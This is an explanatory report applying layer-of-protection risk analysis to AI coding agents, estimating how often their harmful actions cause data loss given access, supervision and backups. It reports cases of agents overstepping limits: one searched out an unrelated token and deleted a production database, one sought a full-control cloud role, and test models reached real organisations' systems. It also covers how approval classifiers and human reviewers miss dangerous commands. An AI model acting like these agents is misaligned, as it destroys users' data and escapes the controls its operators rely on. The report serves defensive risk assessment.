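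This is a problem for LOPA, because an initiating event frequency is a quantity. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 1, while a frequency has no upper limit. An analyst could therefore ask experts only for the chance of an attempt at each opportunity, rather than for attempts per year. The company can count its own sessions and estimate how many contain an opportunity. Asking for a probability helps less when the probability is tiny. Estimates of 0.1% and 0.001% look close, but the yearly frequencies calculated from them differ by a factor of 100.

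Murray and colleagues also used language models as simulated experts so that they could fill in all nine of their models. The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts, but they often gave lower quantities and expressed less uncertainty. A company that used them to estimate the number of attempts might therefore get a figure that was too low and too precise.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that human experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. For example, an expert who had just read about the 48,000 files might overestimate the risk from Windows junctions and underestimate the risk from badly named databases.

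The paper recommends Bayesian methods, with expert opinion as the prior. The more confident the expert is, the more data it takes to correct a wrong opinion. Suppose two experts both expect one attempt per 1,000 database jobs. One is unsure, so the analyst gives this opinion the same weight as data showing half an attempt in 500 jobs. The other is confident of being within about 30%, which carries the weight of 50 attempts in 50,000 jobs. The invented firm then finds six attempts in 1,000 jobs.

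| Evidence | Attempts a year in 2,500 database jobs |
|---|---|
| The firm's data alone | 15 |
| Data and the unsure expert | (0.5 + 6)/(500 + 1,000) × 2,500 ≈ 11 |
| Data and the confident expert | (50 + 6)/(50,000 + 1,000) × 2,500 ≈ 2.7 |

The confident expert's opinion almost cancels out the firm's own evidence. The experts in SaferAI's study differed greatly in how sure they were of their ranges, so an analyst should limit the weight of any one opinion.

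### Whether to use numbers at all

Some risk specialists think that analysts shouldn't be making these estimates yet. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that probabilistic methods are impractical for systems built on language models. Such methods define total risk as a sum over all possible bad events:

R = Σ fᵢcᵢ

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of event i and cᵢ is the harm it does. The sum works well when engineers can list the events and only the frequencies are in doubt. Gutfraind and Bier argue that with language models, nobody can list every event, there are few data on the frequencies, and attackers adapt to the defences they find.

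One catalogue lists more than 100 strategies from other fields that don't need frequencies. For example, an engineer can design an agent to stop and call a person whenever something unusual happens, without knowing how often that will be. Several different filters can check the same output, in case one misses something. The evidence for the catalogue as a whole is thin. When a team reviewed it for ways to reduce false statements by a language model, they judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to them, and had already considered or used another 31%. Their review shows that the catalogue can suggest ideas, but it doesn't compare the results with those of a probabilistic analysis.

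The fuel depots are better evidence for their position. Company A calculated that it had no shortfall in safety and concluded that its existing protection was enough. The reviewers thought the initiating event frequencies were too low and asked for a detailed check. An engineer who had admitted to not knowing the frequency might have installed an automatic shut-off.

But the reviewers could find Company A's mistake because the company had written down every factor. If it had written only that an overfill was "very unlikely", they would have had nothing to check. Murray and colleagues make the same argument for AI. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, the model clearly needs revising, but a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. They don't claim that their own figures are accurate. In the cyberattack study, they advise against basing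 decisions on the exact numbers, which they publish so that experts can see where they disagree.

It is also unclear how much the depots' numbers influenced their decisions. Eleven of the 15 studies recommended a new or better shut-off system, although their starting frequencies differed enormously. The conclusion may have been robust to those differences, or the engineers may have already known what they wanted to recommend. HSE preferred automatic shut-off wherever possible, whatever the result of the calculation.

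Gutfraind and Bier accept that analysts can estimate frequencies as data accumulate, and that this may lead to more cost-effective safeguards. Writing in May 2025, they thought such data were rarely available for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published rates from real and replayed work, which weakens the objection for common attempts but not for attackers who change their methods or for events that nobody has listed.

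Broad bands are a reasonable compromise for common attempts. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to rate the likelihood of AI harms in bands that span orders of magnitude, which is about as precise as LOPA needs. The invented firm might claim between 10 and 100 attempts a year. If it reviewed all its sessions with a perfect monitor and found no attempts in four months, the claim would probably be too high, because even at ten a year there would be only a 4% chance of finding none. If it found 60 in that time, the claim would be too low.

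A company could not check a claim of 0.01 attempts a year in this way, because it would need about 300 years to rule out a higher rate. For attempts that rare, it is sounder to follow Gutfraind and Bier's advice and choose safeguards that would still be adequate if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 100.

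## How access, supervision and backups turn attempts into harm

The invented firm's agents make about 35 attempts at harmful actions a year, after the correction for attempts its monitor missed. Most of them may do no damage. An agent might try to delete a production table from a session that can't reach production, or it might succeed and the firm might lose only the half hour it takes to restore a backup. To estimate how often attempts cause harm, the analyst needs a probability for each of these circumstances.

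### Conditions before and after the attempt

AIChE's *Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in LOPA* separates the two kinds of condition at the point where a dangerous material or energy is released. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is the moment when the harmful command takes effect.

| Condition | Applies | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Production credentials within reach | Before | List every credential the session can read, and test what each one can do |
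| Live network connection | Before | Try to reach outside systems from the agent's environment |
| Unattended session | Before | Read the session's settings and approval rules, and check when the user was last active |
| No usable backup | After | Run restore drills |
| Late discovery | After | Compare the dates of past mistakes with the dates when someone noticed them |
| Sensitivity of the data | After | Classify what the agent can read or send |

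Chastain's *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* calls such factors some of the most contentious in LOPA. One reason, according to AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers*, is that companies generally can't audit or test conditional modifiers the way they test protection layers. For example, a company wouldn't release a cloud of petrol vapour at a depot to see whether it ignites. This objection is weaker for agents, because a company can delete a copy of its database and try to restore it.

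The conditions that matter after an attempt depend on the kind of harm, so a backup that protects against deletion doesn't help against a leak. For a leaked password, the modifier might be the chance that the password still works when a stranger finds it. For a runaway cloud bill, it might be the chance that nobody checks the account over a weekend.

### A first estimate for the firm

Suppose all 35 attempts are to delete data. One in five comes from a session with access to production credentials, one in four happens while nobody is monitoring the session, and the firm lacks a usable backup one time in ten.

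35 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.175 harms a year

That is about one serious loss every six years. The result depends heavily on the assumption that every attempt is a deletion. If seven of the 35 were leaks, the backup factor wouldn't apply to them, and those seven alone would cause 7 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.35 harms a year, twice the original total.

The 0.25 covers only unattended sessions, so using it also assumes that users in all the other sessions stop every harmful command.

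### How often somebody is watching

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That is an upper bound, because staff checked the model that classified the calls and found that it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none. Its labels of no involvement were nearly always right. So at least 27% of calls probably had no human in the loop, which is close to the firm's figure of 25%.

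Supervision was less common on more complex tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Data from Claude Code support the second explanation. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent with full auto-approval, in which it acts without asking, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. If a firm measures its unattended share when it first adopts agents, that share could therefore double within a year or two.

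Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. That figure is already out of date, because in August the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

The session's mode can also make supervision look better than it is. About 48% of active command-line users had written rules that automatically approve any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, which gives an agent nearly the same freedom. Even when these users are at the screen in a mode that asks for approval, they may never see a prompt for a harmful command. An audit of session settings has to include these rules.

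Users who turn on auto-approval may still be watching. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns and new users in about 5%, which suggests that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Whether this prevents harm depends on how fast the harm happens. Someone who looks in every ten minutes can stop a load test that is running up a bill, but not a deletion that finishes in seconds. The most common reasons for interrupting were fairly mundane. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

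### How many dangerous commands people stop

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

If the firm's users do no better, the supervision factor has to include most of the attempts in attended sessions:

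0.25 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 0.90

The harm frequency rises to:

35 × 0.2 × 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.63 harms a year

That is one loss about every 19 months instead of every six years.

The 13.6% figure may be too low for real work, because the testers had no project to lose, and a developer whose company depends on a database may read more carefully. Users also seem to take some kinds of approval more seriously than others. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual commands, although most of those commands are presumably harmless.

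The figure may also be too high, because the command in the study was obviously dangerous and real ones may not be. SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, retold a developer's Reddit post from July 2026 about an agent that wiped all 22 tables of a personal project's live database. The agent had run a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database that it can erase, and the agent had given it the address of the live one. A user could easily approve that command without realizing it would delete data.

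The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

| Share of dangerous commands that attended users stop | Supervision factor | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.44 |
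| 90% (the tank operator in the LOPA example) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.175 |

The highest and lowest values in the table differ by a factor of less than four, because a quarter of the attempts happen when nobody is there to stop them. The firm would learn more from a better estimate of its production access or its backups than from another study of its users' attention.

If the firm switches to auto mode, the classifier is a protection layer, and its miss rate replaces the supervision factor. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on real overeager actions, so the estimate becomes 35 × 0.2 × 0.17 × 0.1 ≈ 0.12 harms a year.

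If the firm kept the human approvals as well, multiplying by a further 0.864 would underestimate how many commands get past both checks, because the classifier and the testers tended to miss the same ones. Anthropic ran the classifier on the same 1,053 commands used in the tester study. It blocked 937, of which the testers had stopped 137, or about 15%. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had stopped only six, or 5%. Both checks therefore missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their errors had been independent. The difference is small because the testers stopped so few commands, and the same overlap would matter more with more careful reviewers.

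### Access that nobody had counted

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. According to the AI Incident Database, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS rented its servers from another company, Railway.

The founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete the volume in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes.

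The probability of production access in this session was one, because a file on the disk gave the agent that access. An analyst who looked only at the task would have set it to zero. Crane complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, asking developers which systems their agents use would not have revealed the problem. A permission audit has to start from everything the agent can read, then try each credential against a harmless copy of each system.

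Agents can also expand their access during a session. At Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data tried to get a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked it. An audit of the agent's access at the start of the session would not have included that role.

A network connection can also escape notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left a connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the tests knew about the connection. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every network path before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped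 expose it sooner.

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident. All four came from tests that the same partner built, so an analyst shouldn't treat them as four independent failures of the network condition. If the connection is open in one of these tests, it may well be open in others.

Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if their instructions had told them the internet was real, and that difference could include how often they made attempts. An attempt rate from tests described to the models as sealed may therefore be wrong for agents that know they are connected, so the analyst can't simply multiply it by the chance of an open connection.

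### Whether the backup works

The firm's 0.1 for "no usable backup" could come from two measurements. Suppose that one restore drill in 20 fails. Suppose also that one deletion in 20 goes unnoticed until the firm has overwritten its last good backup. Then the chance that the firm can't recover its data is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.1

A company needs 29 successful drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten backup restores fail. At one drill a month, that takes nearly two and a half years.

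The PocketOS case shows a weakness in ordinary backup drills, which test whether a backup can be restored but not whether an agent could delete it. Crane says Railway kept a volume's backups inside that volume, so the same command removed both. The newest backup he could still find was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded from the volume to its backups and made them look unavailable.

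Suppose that in a third of the firm's cases, the credentials that reach production also reach the backups, and that the agent's command destroys both. The probability of having no usable backup becomes:

1/3 + 2/3 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.4

The harm frequency is then:

35 × 0.2 × 0.90 × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 harms a year

This is about one loss every five months, more than 14 times the first estimate, although the agents make the same number of attempts as before. In a drill that could detect the problem, an engineer would use a copy of the agent's credentials to delete a copy of the database and everything connected to it, and then try to recover the data.

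Whether a deletion can be undone can also depend on how it was made. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their servers, gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used had no such delay. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway employee told a customer who had lost a volume that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent, in a support forum thread titled *Postgress volume lost*. A company that had tested undoing deletions in the dashboard would have measured a recovery rate that didn't apply to its agents. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to both routes.

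PocketOS recovered its data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), because Railway also keeps off-site copies for disaster recovery. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). By then the disruption had lasted about 30 hours. PocketOS had been running on the three-month-old backup, and Crane had spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

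Whether a usable backup existed depends on the harm in question. The off-site copies prevented permanent loss of data, but they came too late to prevent a day without current records. The firm has to define the harm before it runs its drills, and each drill should record how long the recovery took as well as whether it worked.

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, after the production company gave it access to a server. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this and blamed human error and a failed backup. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) pointed out that TV4's first statement didn't completely rule out a role for AI. Five days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation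 had found no AI involvement. The case therefore shouldn't count as an attempt by an agent.

It is still relevant to the backup factor, because a backup that fails after a person's mistake would probably fail after an agent's too. A firm can therefore use its staff's accidental deletions as extra evidence instead of waiting for its agents to cause some. It should use its own complete records for this, since newspapers rarely report a deletion that a backup reversed. In the Swedish case, the recovery was partial. The raw footage survived, so the company could edit the season again, but the premiere moved from November into 2027. In the Reddit case, backups and other sources restored most but not all of the data. A single yes-or-no factor suits such cases poorly, so a firm might do better to run separate calculations for total loss and for a long delay.

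A working backup may not help if the damage is discovered too late. In August, Anthropic found the fourth of its test incidents, which dated from January. By July, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If an agent had quietly corrupted a company's data from January to August, and the company kept backups for only 30 days, it would have had no clean copy left. Analysts can estimate the usual delay before discovery from past mistakes, but the estimate will be too short because it leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

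### Linked conditions and double counting

All these factors should be shares of attempts, but analysts can easily use shares of sessions by mistake. Suppose that 35% of the firm's database jobs can reach production credentials and no other sessions can. Database jobs are 5% of sessions, so a permission audit would find production access in 1.75% of sessions. But database jobs produce 58% of the attempts, so about 20% of attempts have production access. An analyst who used the audit's 0.0175 would expect 0.6 attempts on production a year, when the true number is seven. A similar problem arises in risk analysis for plants, where Casey's *Limitations and misuse of LOPA* singles out modifiers based on exposure times as an area where analysts go wrong.

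Linked conditions cause a different error. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.25 is valid only if attempts with production access are as likely as others to happen unattended. Anthropic's 87% and 67% suggest otherwise, at least if production work tends to be complex. The correct calculation uses a conditional probability:

P(access and unattended) = P(access) × P(unattended, given access)

If 60% of the attempts with production access are unattended, the first estimate rises from 0.175 to 0.42 harms a year. The later estimate rises only from 0.63 to 0.66, because users stop so few commands that their presence makes little difference. Given their separate probabilities, production access, absent users and missing backups could occur together in at most 10% of attempts. That would give 3.5 harms a year, 20 times the first estimate.

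The best remedy is to measure the conditions together. For each confirmed attempt, a reviewer can record which credentials the session could access, whether anyone was watching it, and whether the agent could reach the backups. Because the firm has only seven attempts on production a year, it will also need to look at similar sessions that had no attempt.

A human approver can easily enter the calculation twice. An analyst might include the 0.25 for unattended sessions and then add an approval step as a protection layer, with the failure probability of 0.1 that LOPA gave the tank operator:

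35 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0175 harms a year

That is one loss in 57 years, 36 times rarer than the estimate based on the tester study. The factor of 0.25 had already removed every attempt that an attending user might stop. Nobody is there to approve or refuse the remaining attempts, so the approval layer has no effect on them.

The logged rate may also include a condition already. The firm's reviewers counted harmful commands even when the session lacked permission to carry them out, so multiplying by 0.2 for production access is correct. If they had counted only commands that could reach production, multiplying by 0.2 would make the result five times too low. Similarly, Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests found the incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate already reflects how often the connection was open, so multiplying it by the chance of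 an open connection would count the condition twice.

Some companies avoid most of these errors by allowing a condition or modifier only if it lowers the frequency at least tenfold, a practice AIChE's guidance mentions. Under that rule, the invented firm would drop its factors for production access and supervision and keep only the 0.1 for backups, which gives 3.5 harms a year. That equals the figure for conditions that coincide as often as possible, so the estimate is cautious and doesn't depend on how access and supervision are linked. If the agents' credentials give them access to the backups and the 0.1 becomes 0.4, the firm must drop that factor too and plan for 35 harms a year until it fixes the credentials or adds a protection layer it can test.

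A yearly average can also hide a short period of much higher risk, which AIChE calls peak risk and advises companies to manage separately. Suppose the firm moves its database to a new provider and gives every session production access for one week. The yearly average for production access rises only from 0.2 to about 0.22, but during that week the factor is 1 and the expected rate of harm is five times the normal rate. Before the move, the firm could make an extra backup and store it where none of the agents' credentials can reach it.
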